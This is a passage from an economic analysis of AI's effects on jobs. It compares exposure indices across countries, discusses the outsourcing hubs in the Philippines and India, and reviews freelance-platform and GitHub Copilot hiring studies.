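The national figure depends on how many people hold each job. In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, 80 farmers and builders score 0.15, 15 shop assistants score 0.4, and five clerks score 0.6. The average score is 0.21, but only 20% of workers are in exposed jobs, and the 5% who are clerks are the only ones at high risk of automation. Researchers publish all three kinds of figure as "exposure", although more than half of the 0.21 comes from farmers and builders, whom the other two figures exclude.

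Different exposure indices mostly agree. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares six of them and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This agreement is limited evidence that the indices are accurate, because most of them break jobs into tasks in the same way and then ask experts or language models what AI can do. The World Bank also warns that the scores are based on fixed descriptions of today's tasks, so they go out of date as AI improves. None of the indices measures the review share, which had the largest effect on the cost of AI work in the earlier example.

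### Automation and assistance in 135 countries

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, applied the ILO–NASK index to 135 countries that together have two-thirds of the world's employment. Gmyrek works at the ILO, and the other two work for the World Bank. They found that about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with about 15% in low-income ones. Most of the difference is in jobs at risk of automation. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives the split:

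| Share of jobs | At risk of automation | Could become more productive with AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| Developing countries | 4.5% | 16.2% |

These percentages seem to favour the high-wage-first forecast, but by a rough count more than half of the jobs at risk of automation are in developing countries. Those countries have about 80% of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. Out of every 100 workers in the world, about 3.6 are in at-risk jobs in developing countries (80 × 4.5%) and about 2.8 are in at-risk jobs in rich ones (20 × 14.2%).

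Gmyrek and colleagues then asked whether exposed workers have internet access, using data for 49 countries. Of the 442 million jobs there that AI could make more productive, 67 million are held by people without internet access. AI could help shop assistants answer customers or keep track of stock, for example. Shop assistants are 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland are online, compared with only 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. Clerks and other office workers are usually online even in poor countries. In low-income countries, 13.2% of college graduates are in jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI sooner than the gains.

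Their measure of internet access is imperfect because some surveys ask about the worker's household and others about personal use. For 18 of the countries, they had to predict access with a model that was right 83% of the time where they could check it. Access matters a great deal for a shop assistant who would use AI herself, but less for a clerk whose employer, or that employer's foreign client, can replace her with software that runs elsewhere.

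The researchers also tested whether the same job title means the same work everywhere. Skills surveys from 46 countries record how often workers read, solve problems that take at least half an hour, persuade people or do physical work. In rich countries, more exposed jobs generally involve more analytical work, except for the clerical jobs with the highest exposure. In middle-income countries, the share of analytical work is lower and rises less with exposure, so workers with an exposed job title spend more of their time on routine or manual tasks. When they adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

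Standard scores therefore probably overstate exposure in poorer countries, though part of the gap may come from the data. Most of the surveys from poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only cities. Many respondents also skipped questions, so the researchers predicted the mix of tasks from how much each person used a computer.

The adjustment could also understate exposure in the outsourcing hubs. A claims clerk in Manila who works for an American insurer follows the insurer's procedures and uses its software, so her work probably resembles an American clerk's more than a Philippine town hall clerk's. Lowering the Philippine score because the average local office job is less analytical would lower it for her too.

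### Office jobs that may never develop

In low-income countries, less than 3% of workers are in jobs at risk of automation, so AI could not cause many layoffs there now. Gmyrek and colleagues worry more about the clerical jobs these countries have not yet created. As today's rich countries developed, clerical work gave many women their first paid job and young people a start in a career. If AI does that work before poorer countries have built up many such jobs, those countries may never get them. Gmyrek and colleagues call this the "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which a country loses factory jobs before it has become rich.

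Office jobs are among the best available in poor countries. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth.

The prediction of a bypass is based on today's mix of jobs, and it could be wrong if cheaper office work creates enough new demand. The Philippines and India added office jobs faster than local demand allowed by selling the work to foreigners. A country that wanted to copy them now would have to offer clients something better or cheaper than an AI agent, and it would also have to compete with the established hubs. The offshore-first forecast covers workers who already have these jobs, so it misses the jobs that a new entrant would never gain. If a contract goes to an AI agent instead of a new call centre in a country without an outsourcing industry, the jobs it would have created do not appear in layoff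 figures.

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality*, look at where displaced office workers might go. They model a Latin American economy that imports its AI and where about half of workers are informal, meaning that they work without contracts or social insurance. In the model, cheaper AI pushes more people into informal work if it replaces formal workers, but expands formal employment if it makes them more useful. The result depends almost entirely on how easily AI substitutes for formal labour, which is an assumption of the model.

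### Why two global rankings disagree

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) estimates that current technology could take over a meaningful part of 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan and 61.6% in China, a nineteenfold difference. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) covers 141 countries and finds a much narrower range, with Luxembourg (0.37) only 2.6 times as exposed as Burundi (0.14).

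| | Garg and colleagues | Murugan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any automation, from payroll software to robots | AI |
| Who rated the tasks | A language model | Workers and experts (the ILO–NASK index) |
| Ratings differ by country | Yes | No |
| National figure | Share of a fixed list of tasks | Average score of the country's workers |

Garg and colleagues had a language model rate 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, based on how far available technology could take over the task there at an acceptable quality and cost. Poor countries look much less exposed under this method, because a task that is easy to automate in Germany may not be worth automating where wages are low and software is scarce. Murugan and colleagues give an occupation the same score in every country, so their estimates differ between countries only because of how many people do each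 kind of job.

Averages also narrow the range of country scores. Subsistence farmers have a low but nonzero score in the ILO–NASK index and account for 69% of Burundi's total, which keeps the country's figure from falling close to zero even though AI can do little of their work.

The Atlas figures don't account for how many people do each task. China's 61.6% is a share of a list of American tasks, regardless of how many Chinese workers do them. That share also includes tasks that factory robots could do. In high-income countries, machines that do physical work account for about a quarter of the tasks that technology could take over. Murugan and colleagues have no figure for China because they lacked sufficiently detailed job data.

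The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation between countries in Murugan and colleagues' scores, so the scores are close to a measure of that share, which is 61% in the United States and 14% in India. The Atlas contains more information about each country, but it depends on one language model's ratings. When Garg and colleagues repeated the exercise with a second model, without naming any country, the two models' ratings of whether a task was exposed matched only 75% of the time.

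The Atlas's most useful result for the outsourcing hubs is that clerical, transactional and routine information work is already exposed to AI in countries with low incomes. Exposure in computing and business administration rises steeply as countries get richer.

### What national averages hide about the hubs

Murugan and colleagues score AI exposure at 0.323 in the United States, 0.252 in the Philippines and 0.217 in India. The Philippines and India, the two main offshoring hubs, score much lower than the United States, their biggest client. But the scores combine call-centre agents with farmers and drivers, so they don't show how exposed the offshored jobs are.

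The Philippine Department of Finance's *48.6M Filipinos employed in October, formal jobs on the rise* puts total employment at 48.62 million in October 2025, so the share of the outsourcing industry's 1.9 million jobs was

1.9 ÷ 48.62 = 3.9%

The total for April 2026, 48.89 million in Human Resources Online's *Employment in the Philippines rose to 48.89mn in April 2026*, gives the same share. (The World Development Report puts outsourcing employment at only about 1.3 million, which would be 2.7%. That figure is probably older or leaves out part of the industry.)

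| Philippine outsourcing industry | Share of national total |
|---|---|
| Employment, 2025 | 3.9% |
| GDP (measured by revenue), 2024 | 8.2% |
| Services exports, 2024 | 64% |

The GDP and export shares come from AMRO. If the industry lost a tenth of its jobs and revenue, total employment would fall by about 0.4%, which a labour survey might barely detect. The lost revenue would equal about 0.8% of GDP and more than 6% of services exports. Only remittances bring more foreign currency into the country, so the loss could also weaken the peso.

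The industry is one of the world's largest concentrations of exposed office work, but it raises the Philippine exposure score by only about 0.014 if its workers are assumed to score 0.6 on average. They would then contribute 0.039 × 0.6 = 0.023 to the national score of 0.252. Without them, the rest of the country would average about 0.238, almost the same as Sri Lanka.

The 3.9% of Philippine workers in the offshoring industry also do very similar work. AMRO reports that contact centres had 89% of the industry's jobs and 83% of its revenue in 2024, so an AI agent that can handle ordinary calls would compete with most of the industry at once. Women would probably bear more of the loss than men. Murugan and colleagues score Filipino women's exposure to AI at 0.296 and men's at 0.221, because women hold more of the office and sales jobs. In India, women score lower than men (0.200 against 0.224)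 because a larger share of working women are in farming and household businesses.

Murugan and colleagues account for one kind of income from abroad, remittances. Tajikistan's own exposure score is low, at 0.222, but remittances equal almost half of its GDP and come mostly from Russia, which is more exposed. Including them raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300. Outsourcing income could be treated similarly, but the risk is more direct. An American client can buy AI to do the work of a call-centre agent in Manila, whereas a Tajik family loses income if AI replaces a relative working in Russia.

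### Offshorable jobs and exposed jobs

The same occupations often rate highly for both offshorability and AI exposure. The table lists Blinder's offshorability scores next to the ILO–NASK index gradients, which Gmyrek and colleagues describe for broad groups of jobs.

| Occupation | Offshorability (Blinder) | AI exposure (ILO–NASK) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-entry keyers | 100 | High: clerical work, gradients 3–4 |
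| Telephone customer service | 94 | High: clerical work, gradients 3–4 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 93 | High: clerical work, gradients 3–4 |
| Programmers | 76–100 | High: computing professionals, gradients 3–4 |
| Most factory jobs | 51–75 | Low: manual tasks |
| Sales managers | 26 | Moderate: managers, mostly gradients 1–2 |
| Taxi drivers | 0–25 | Some: drivers, mostly gradient 1 |

The first four occupations are the core business of the hubs, but many Americans still do these jobs. The ratings therefore show that AI can attempt the work, but not which country's workers it will replace. That depends on the costs of switching to AI and reviewing its output, and on how much of the work stayed onshore.

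Factory jobs are offshorable but barely exposed to AI, and the reverse is true of some other jobs. A hotel receptionist has to be at the desk, so the job cannot be offshored under Blinder's first question. Yet much of the work consists of bookings, messages and standard questions, and this kind of clerical work ranks among the most exposed in the index. An agent could take over those tasks, so that fewer people are needed at the desk. Lawyers' reading and drafting is exposed in the same way. Offshoring never put much pressure on these workers. If AI does, the savings will be large because their wages are high, and hardly anyone offshore does the same job for the same client. The high-wage-first forecast is therefore strongest for jobs that are exposed but not offshorable.

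Gmyrek and colleagues and Murugan and colleagues compare AI exposure with task content and other exposure indices rather than with offshorability, but their results suggest that exposure and offshorability would be positively correlated. Murugan and colleagues find that the O*NET items most closely linked to exposure include working with computers, reading comprehension and administrative work, while the strongest negative links are with stamina and physical strength. Jensen and Kletzer's offshorability index scores jobs in much the same way, though it also gives lower scores to jobs that involve personal contact, which protects jobs less from AI than from offshoring.

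Calculating the correlation would be fairly simple. Blinder scored American occupations, and Murugan and colleagues have already converted two American exposure indices to the ILO's occupation codes. Across 40 broad groups of jobs, both indices had correlations of about 0.95 with the ILO–NASK scores. The harder problem is that groups this broad hide differences between occupations, since one contains both lawyers and musicians.

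Unlike offshorability ratings, exposure scores show how much exposure varies among the tasks within a job. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research in which demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased when exposure was concentrated in some of the tasks. A forecaster could use this variation to distinguish data-entry keyers, who do one exposed task all day, from actuaries, who also have to explain and defend their estimates. Blinder rated the two jobs almost equally offshorable.

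### Where people already use AI

Actual use differs between countries far more than exposure does. The World Development Report estimates that about 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use it as one in a low-income country, although exposure was only about three times as high. The estimates come from web traffic and count internet addresses, so someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and an office computer may count twice, which probably exaggerates use in rich countries.

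The World Bank also surveyed firms in 2026, in the United States and in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand:

| Share of firms using AI, 2026 | United States | Average of six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Agents or process automation, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Agents or process automation, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

The gap is widest for agents in larger firms, where replacing whole processes would save the most. The survey does not include the Philippines, and it covers formal firms in many industries, so it does not show how much the outsourcing firms use AI. They probably use it much more than the average firm in their countries, because AI use is highest in computing and professional services, and exporters tend to use it more than other firms.

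Murugan and colleagues compared their exposure scores with use of Claude in February 2026, ChatGPT in 2025 and a range of AI tools that Microsoft tracked in early 2026. A country whose score is 0.10 higher has, on average, about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person, and in Microsoft's data its share of working-age people who use AI is about 20 percentage points higher. The scores predict use well, but they add almost nothing to a prediction based on a country's income and its share of white-collar jobs. Use is therefore poor evidence that the index has identified the right occupations.

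High use in rich countries gives some support to the high-wage-first forecast, because onshore workers and their managers are the first to find out what AI can do. It is weaker evidence of whose jobs are at risk, because the Claude and ChatGPT data cover only Anthropic's and OpenAI's own apps, and Microsoft counts only visits to AI websites and apps. If an American insurer moved the work of its Manila claims desk to an AI agent built into its own software, the change might not show up in any of these figures for either country.

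## Measured effects of AI on freelance markets and company hiring

A job can be exposed to AI for years without anyone losing it, so economists have looked for early losses on freelance websites, where clients decide every few weeks whether to buy more work. They have also studied large companies that bought an AI coding assistant, because the seller knows when each company bought it. On the websites, demand for the work AI does well fell by about a fifth to a third, relative to other work, in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The companies slowed their hiring of programmers, but the programmers already there mostly stayed.

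### A platform where most work crosses a border

*Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) uses records from a global freelance platform from January 2022 to December 2024. The platform's clients are mostly in the United States, Australia and Britain, and its workers are mostly in developing countries, especially in South Asia. About 91% of transactions cross a border, so the platform is a small, fast-moving version of services offshoring.

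Clients tag each contract with the skills it needs, such as proofreading or Android development, and the platform has more than 2,700 of these tags. Betai and Chen asked a GPT model to rate from 0 to 1 how well generative AI, with minimal human input, could do the tasks behind each skill compared with a person. They asked 100 times per skill and averaged the ratings. Software engineering scored 0.94, proofreading 0.91, soldering 0.29 and organising a flash mob 0.13.

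They then compared how demand for more and less exposed skills changed after ChatGPT's release, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose contracts for proofreading fall by 40% and contracts for soldering fall by 10%. Soldering serves as a guide to what would have happened to proofreading without AI, so the method attributes a fall of a third to AI (0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67). Betai and Chen did this for all the skills at once, and estimated how much further demand fell for each extra unit of exposure. Their main results are for work done in developing countries:

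| Outcome | Estimate per unit of exposure (log points) | Standard error | Fall at exposure of 0.65 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of contracts | −0.820 | 0.147 | 41% | 29–51% |
| Number of contracts | −0.608 | 0.089 | 33% | 25–40% |
| Active buyers | −0.601 | 0.085 | 32% | 25–39% |
| Active workers | −0.612 | 0.079 | 33% | 26–39% |

The last two columns convert the estimates into percentages, which takes some care. Betai and Chen give the average exposure as 0.65, and 0.82 × 0.65 = 0.53. In one place they therefore report that the value of contracts fell by 53%. But 0.53 is in log points, which are close to percentages only when a change is small. The conversion is

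e^(−0.53) − 1 = −0.41

so the fall is about 41%. Elsewhere Betai and Chen give 43% for value and 34% for contracts, and both would follow from an average exposure of about 0.69. The difference between 41% and 43% doesn't matter much when the margin of error runs from 29% to 51%.

"At average exposure" means compared with a skill that AI cannot do at all, and no skill on the platform scores zero. Comparing two real skills is safer. By the same estimates, proofreading lost about 31% of its contracts relative to soldering. The least exposed skills are also an odd baseline, because they include physical work that a remote platform hardly sells, such as firefighting, and defunct products such as MySpace and Google Wave. If demand for those skills was changing for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimates will be off by an unknown amount. Running the model 100 times removes random noise from the scores,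 but not any consistent error in how the model rates what AI can do.

Betai and Chen found the effect in developing countries but not in rich ones, which is the most important result for the offshore-first forecast. However, they don't give an estimate or a margin of error for rich countries, and most of the platform's workers are elsewhere, so an effect there may have been too hard to detect. Rich-country freelancers may also do different work under the same tag. "Writing" covers both product descriptions and grant applications, and American clients tended to keep grant applications in the US long before ChatGPT. The gap is unlikely to last in markets where the two groups compete directly, because earlier platform research by Brinatti and colleagues found that freelancers' rates follow their competitors' rates quite closely.

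### Who kept the remaining work

Clients who stayed on the platform signed fewer contracts but spent more on each, and they offered larger budgets for jobs in skills highly exposed to AI. Betai and Chen think these clients gave the routine tasks to AI and kept hiring people for the complicated ones.

The workers who stayed had a similar experience. At average exposure, they won 37% fewer contracts each, but the average contract was worth 41% more. Multiplying the two gives

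0.63 × 1.41 = 0.89

or about 11% less income, which Betai and Chen could not distinguish from no change. A freelancer who survived was therefore roughly as well off as before. But about a third of the active workers in an average skill had gone, and their losses don't appear in that figure.

The higher value per contract seems to hold only for continuing clients and workers. In the main estimates, total contract value fell by a larger percentage than the number of contracts, which implies that the average contract in an exposed skill was worth about 13% less. Perhaps the people who left had been doing some of the better-paid work, or newcomers were working for less. The estimates also come from different samples, so they may not be fully consistent with each other.

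The remaining work went to fewer people, with the top 1% of workers' share of jobs and earnings rising by 17 to 20 percentage points. On a platform like this, a client can hire the most highly rated person in the world for slightly more money, and someone who uses AI to work faster can take on more clients. A freelancer outside the top group could lose most of their work even if total spending on their skill held up.

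Many freelancers tried to adapt by changing skills, mostly to ones close to their old skills, and they tended to pick ones more exposed to AI. Moves into skills that involve dealing with people were also more common. Betai and Chen found no general shift into AI skills, although the freelancers who added them gained the most.

### What other platform studies found

Three earlier studies covered shorter periods and measured different things.

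Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 freelancers on Upwork until April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Monthly earnings of writers, editors and proofreaders fell by 5.2% relative to freelancers in less affected occupations, and the number of jobs they started fell by 2%. The 2% probably understates the loss, because most freelancers start no job in a typical month and Hui and colleagues transformed the counts in a way that makes small changes around zero hard to read as percentages. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of the usual rate.

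Hui and colleagues repeated the test for designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, and found almost identical losses. This is good evidence that AI caused them, since a general slump in freelance writing would not explain a fall in design work that began at a different time. They also found that good reviews, high past earnings and long experience did not protect freelancers, and if anything, the most successful lost more. This fits poorly with the growing share of the top 1%, but Betai and Chen's data run for another 20 months, and AI's effect on top freelancers may have changed by then.

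*Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. With fewer posts, the remaining freelancers competed harder for each one.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 groups of skills and labelled each group as replaceable by language models, helped by them, or unaffected. Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 25% relative to the unaffected groups, but by only 7% in absolute terms. Both figures can hold if posts in the unaffected groups grew by about a quarter over the same period (0.93 ÷ 0.75 = 1.24). Most headline figures from these studies are relative, so they don't mean that a third or a quarter of the work disappeared.

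The losses were concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks. Job posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59%, and those for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Demand nearly tripled for people who could build AI chatbots and grew by 24% for machine-learning programmers. In the groups that AI was supposed to help, clients posted fewer jobs for novices.

| Study | Data run to | Compared with | Fall |
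|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected work | About 10% in the chance of starting a job |
| Demirci and colleagues | Eight months after ChatGPT | Manual-intensive work | 21% in writing and coding posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | September 2023 | Unaffected skills | 25% in posts for replaceable skills |
| Betai and Chen | December 2024 | Less exposed skills | 33% in contracts |

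The falls are larger in rows that cover longer periods, as one would expect if clients were gradually learning to use AI and the tools were improving. But each row uses a different measure and comparison group, so the table can't show how fast the effect grew.

Hui and colleagues probably miss some of the losses because they collected profiles in April 2023, and freelancers who had closed their accounts by then are not in the data. They also can't see whether a writer who lost work on Upwork found it elsewhere. Studies of job posts lack data on where the workers would have been. Clients on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied could name a preferred country, but too many left the field blank for it to be useful.

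### Did the clients buy AI instead?

Freelance platforms can tell when a client stops posting jobs, but not what the client does next. Stevens (2026) could track both in *Payrolls to Prompts* because he works at Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for other businesses. Among firms that bought work through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, more than half were buying none by the second quarter of 2025. Freelance sites' share of all spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

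Some of that fall would have happened without AI. Firms use freelancers for occasional projects, so some firms that were buying in early 2022 would have stopped by three years later anyway. Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less. The heavy users cut their freelance spending more and also spent more on AI. He estimates that they spent about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar less they spent on freelancers, compared with 30 cents for the next-heaviest users.

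These ratios are very rough. Separate estimates for the heavy users show the share of their spending on freelancers falling by 15 percentage points and the share on AI rising by 0.8 points, which gives about 5 cents per dollar rather than 3. The heavy users also spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending may already have been falling before ChatGPT. The ratios also leave out the time employees spend setting up the AI and checking its work. With a review share of 0.2, that time would cost much more than 3 cents.

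The platform studies gave only indirect evidence that clients were replacing freelancers with AI. The payment data show directly that clients who used to hire freelancers now buy AI, but not where those freelancers lived.

### Lower prices for the same work

Clients can also use AI to bargain without replacing anyone. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, 16 thought it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought it was mainly replacing other people, such as beginners or freelancers in other fields.

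A woman who sells marketing and search-engine services described clients who offered less than she asked, telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." The threat was enough to lower the offer, whether or not they could. Another freelancer recalled an informal rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but people now do it for one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva.

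Hasan calls this the "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to stay competitive, but when everyone works faster, clients expect to pay less, so clients get the productivity gain. A web developer said the remaining work comes from clients who build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

Only three of the 30 interviewees talked directly about pressure on prices, and most of the 30 were students whom Hasan had found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The interviews can show how prices fall in a negotiation, but not how often this happens. They fit the main estimates from the global platform, where the value of contracts fell by more than the number of contracts.

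### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

Company hiring is harder to study because companies that buy AI early differ from the others. Raymond and Dillon show that simple comparisons can mislead. Companies that eventually bought GitHub Copilot had hired unusually fast during the technology boom of 2021. After ChatGPT's release, their technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to other companies, yet their technical workforce was about 7% larger relative to other companies than it had been before. Both results mostly reflect the boom and its end, though the first alone would suggest that AI eliminates jobs and the second that it creates them.

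Raymond and Dillon avoided the problem by using the dates of contract reviews. In a large company, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before programmers can install it, and getting them together is slow. The companies in the study all used GitHub's system for storing and managing code, and their staff met GitHub's salespeople about once a year to review the contract. GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. A company with a review that February could easily buy it then, while a company with a review in November would have had to call a special meeting or wait. The dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so they should have little to do with how each company's hiring would otherwise have gone.

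The sample covers 5,414 companies with 45 million workers, including 38% of American programmers, from January 2021 to June 2025. Raymond and Dillon took the hiring figures from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online professional profiles. A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a company still waiting for its review, and its technical hiring was 7.6% lower.

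The 7.6% is the effect of having a review, and most companies did not buy Copilot because of it. Some would have bought it anyway and others never did. To find the effect on those that the review tipped into buying, Raymond and Dillon divided the effect on hiring by the effect on purchases. In the quarterly figures, this gives

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340 log points

or a fall of 29%. For an average company, technical hiring would drop from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

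The 29% estimate is much less certain than the 7.6% estimate because it comes from dividing by a small number, which magnifies any error. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it is compatible with no effect. The 7.6% estimate is statistically significant and needs fewer assumptions. Two checks support the view that Copilot was responsible. Hiring did not fall after reviews held before Copilot existed, and companies did not hire fewer accountants after their reviews, whereas a general hiring freeze would have reduced accountant hiring too.

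### Fewer junior programmers

The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on descriptions of positions that began before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47% of the described work of software engineers and 7% for systems engineers. Among companies that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, though this interval also just includes zero, running from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%.

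The pattern across jobs is better supported than the 40% figure. After a review, junior hiring fell in all four of the most code-heavy roles and rose slightly in the other four, while hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduces this share to 52%. Companies kept hiring experienced software engineers at about the same rate but became choosier. The new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have a graduate degree.

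Nothing suggests that companies dismissed programmers. The number who left hardly changed, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Total technical staff was 1.6% lower after a year, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who lost out were mostly graduates who never got an offer, and their losses are hard to see because they were never on the payroll.

Copilot explains only part of the slump in technology hiring. Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at these companies fell by 29%, which happens to equal the estimated effect of adoption. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on whether companies that would have bought it anyway reacted like those that bought it because of the reviews. The rest has other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

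Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Raymond, at MIT, has had a Microsoft Research fellowship. This connection gave them purchase records that outsiders don't have. Their main finding, that the product reduces hiring of young programmers, does not obviously promote it.

### The result for India

Raymond and Dillon also tested directly whether AI moves programming towards India or away from it. About 58% of the companies employed technical staff in India in 2021 and 2022. For the 4,509 companies with any employees there, the estimates a year after a contract review were:

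| Technical hiring | Estimate (log points) | Standard error | 95% range, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In India | −0.060 | 0.189 | 35% fall to 36% rise |
| In the company's home country | −0.029 | 0.054 | 13% fall to 8% rise |

Hiring in India seems to have fallen about twice as much as hiring at home, as the offshore-first forecast predicts, but the two estimates differ by only 0.031 log points. If their errors are independent, the difference would have to be about 0.39 to be statistically significant. The data would then be equally consistent with a substantial shift of hiring towards India. Both estimates are also effects of having a review, and converting them into effects of Copilot would multiply the estimates and their errors by about five.

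The India estimate is imprecise mainly because only 28% of the companies hired someone for a technical job there in the average quarter, compared with 87% at home. Online profiles also record technical workers better in North America and Europe than elsewhere.

Even a precise estimate would leave out most of the Indian industry. The sample includes only companies based in the Americas and Europe, which excludes Infosys, Wipro and the other Indian suppliers, and it counts only the people those companies hired for their captive centres. If an American bank bought Copilot and then cut its contract with Infosys, the bank's own Indian hiring would not change, so the estimate may understate any fall in Indian programming work.

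### What a faster support agent means for jobs

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in a call centre. It covers customer-support agents, many of them in the Philippines, who received an AI assistant. Their productivity, measured as customer problems resolved per hour, rose 15% on average, as Hasan notes, and the less experienced agents gained most. Teutloff and colleagues, citing an earlier draft, report that the most skilled agents gained almost nothing.

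With a 15% gain, a call centre with 1,000 agents could handle the same calls with about 870 (1,000 ÷ 1.15). Call volume would have to rise by 15% to keep all 1,000 busy, far less than the fivefold growth needed at a review share of 0.2. The extra calls could come from customers who now find it easier to get through, or from the client's remaining onshore centres, as the more-offshoring forecast suggests.

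If the calls don't come, the centre can shrink without dismissing anyone. At the 2003 turnover rate of Indian call centres, about 420 people would leave each year, so the centre could lose 130 agents in less than four months by not replacing those who left. As with the programmers, the people who lost out would be those who had not been hired yet.

Which country gains from the higher productivity also depends on how the client pays. If the client pays for agents' hours, it can ask for the same service with 13% fewer hours, and the supplier loses revenue. If it pays for each problem resolved, the supplier keeps the saving, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

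The study of support agents doesn't show who gets hired. Companies that bought Copilot cut back on beginners in particular, although experiments with programmers have found that beginners gain most from AI assistants, which should make them more attractive to hire. Raymond and Dillon suggest that experienced engineers may be using Copilot to do the simple work they used to hand to juniors. A call centre might respond differently, because supervisors rarely answer routine calls themselves. But the support agents in the study used a tool that advised them during a conversation. An AI agent that handles the whole call would replace the beginner's work instead of improving it.

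### Why platforms and companies show different effects

The platform figures look much worse than the company figures partly because they measure new contracts, which are comparable to new hires, while the number of people on a payroll changes slowly. The average company in Raymond and Dillon's sample had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer recruits in a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. The fairer comparison for the one-third fall in contracts is the similar 29% fall in hiring among companies that adopted Copilot.

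Freelance work is also easier to hand to AI. A client who wants a page translated has already written a description, set a deadline and separated the task from other work. An employee's job combines many tasks, some of which need knowledge of the company. Hui and colleagues point out that a client can also stop hiring freelancers at once, while firms and employees usually have longer commitments to each other. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article about their research, adds that the early effects of AI might therefore not appear in ordinary employment statistics. This makes freelance platforms a useful early warning, but they are a poor guide to the size of AI's later effects. They cover only a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out work done in teams, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

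Outsourced work in Manila or Bangalore falls somewhere between freelance work and work done by a client's own staff. Its tasks are as separate from the client's other work as freelance tasks are, but the contracts last for years, the work runs on the client's own systems, and thousands of people do it together. One would expect AI to affect it later than work on Upwork but earlier than work done by the client's own staff. The offshore-first forecast makes roughly this claim, but none of these studies tests it.

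Most of the platform studies also lack data on which clients used ChatGPT and rely on its release date instead, a weakness the Copilot study was designed to avoid. Interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back when ChatGPT came out. If those cuts reduced demand for writing and coding more than for other freelance work, difference-in-differences would attribute the extra decline to AI. The matching results for image work and the similar trends before ChatGPT's release make this less likely to explain the whole effect, but it could still inflate the estimates.

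The Copilot study, by contrast, covers only one product in large, established companies, so it can't show whether a graduate turned away by one of them found a job at a smaller firm. It also can't show the effects of AI agents. Its data end in June 2025, and until then Copilot mainly suggested lines of code and answered questions in a chat window, while a programmer stayed in charge of each step. Anthropic released the business version of its coding agent, Claude Code, that August, and its competitor Cursor followed in October. Raymond and Dillon think such agents could deepen the fall in hiring or extend it to more senior programmers. They also think some companies may have cut back because they expected too much of AI, and may have to hire again when they run short of experienced staff.

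## Employment in the outsourcing hubs since 2023

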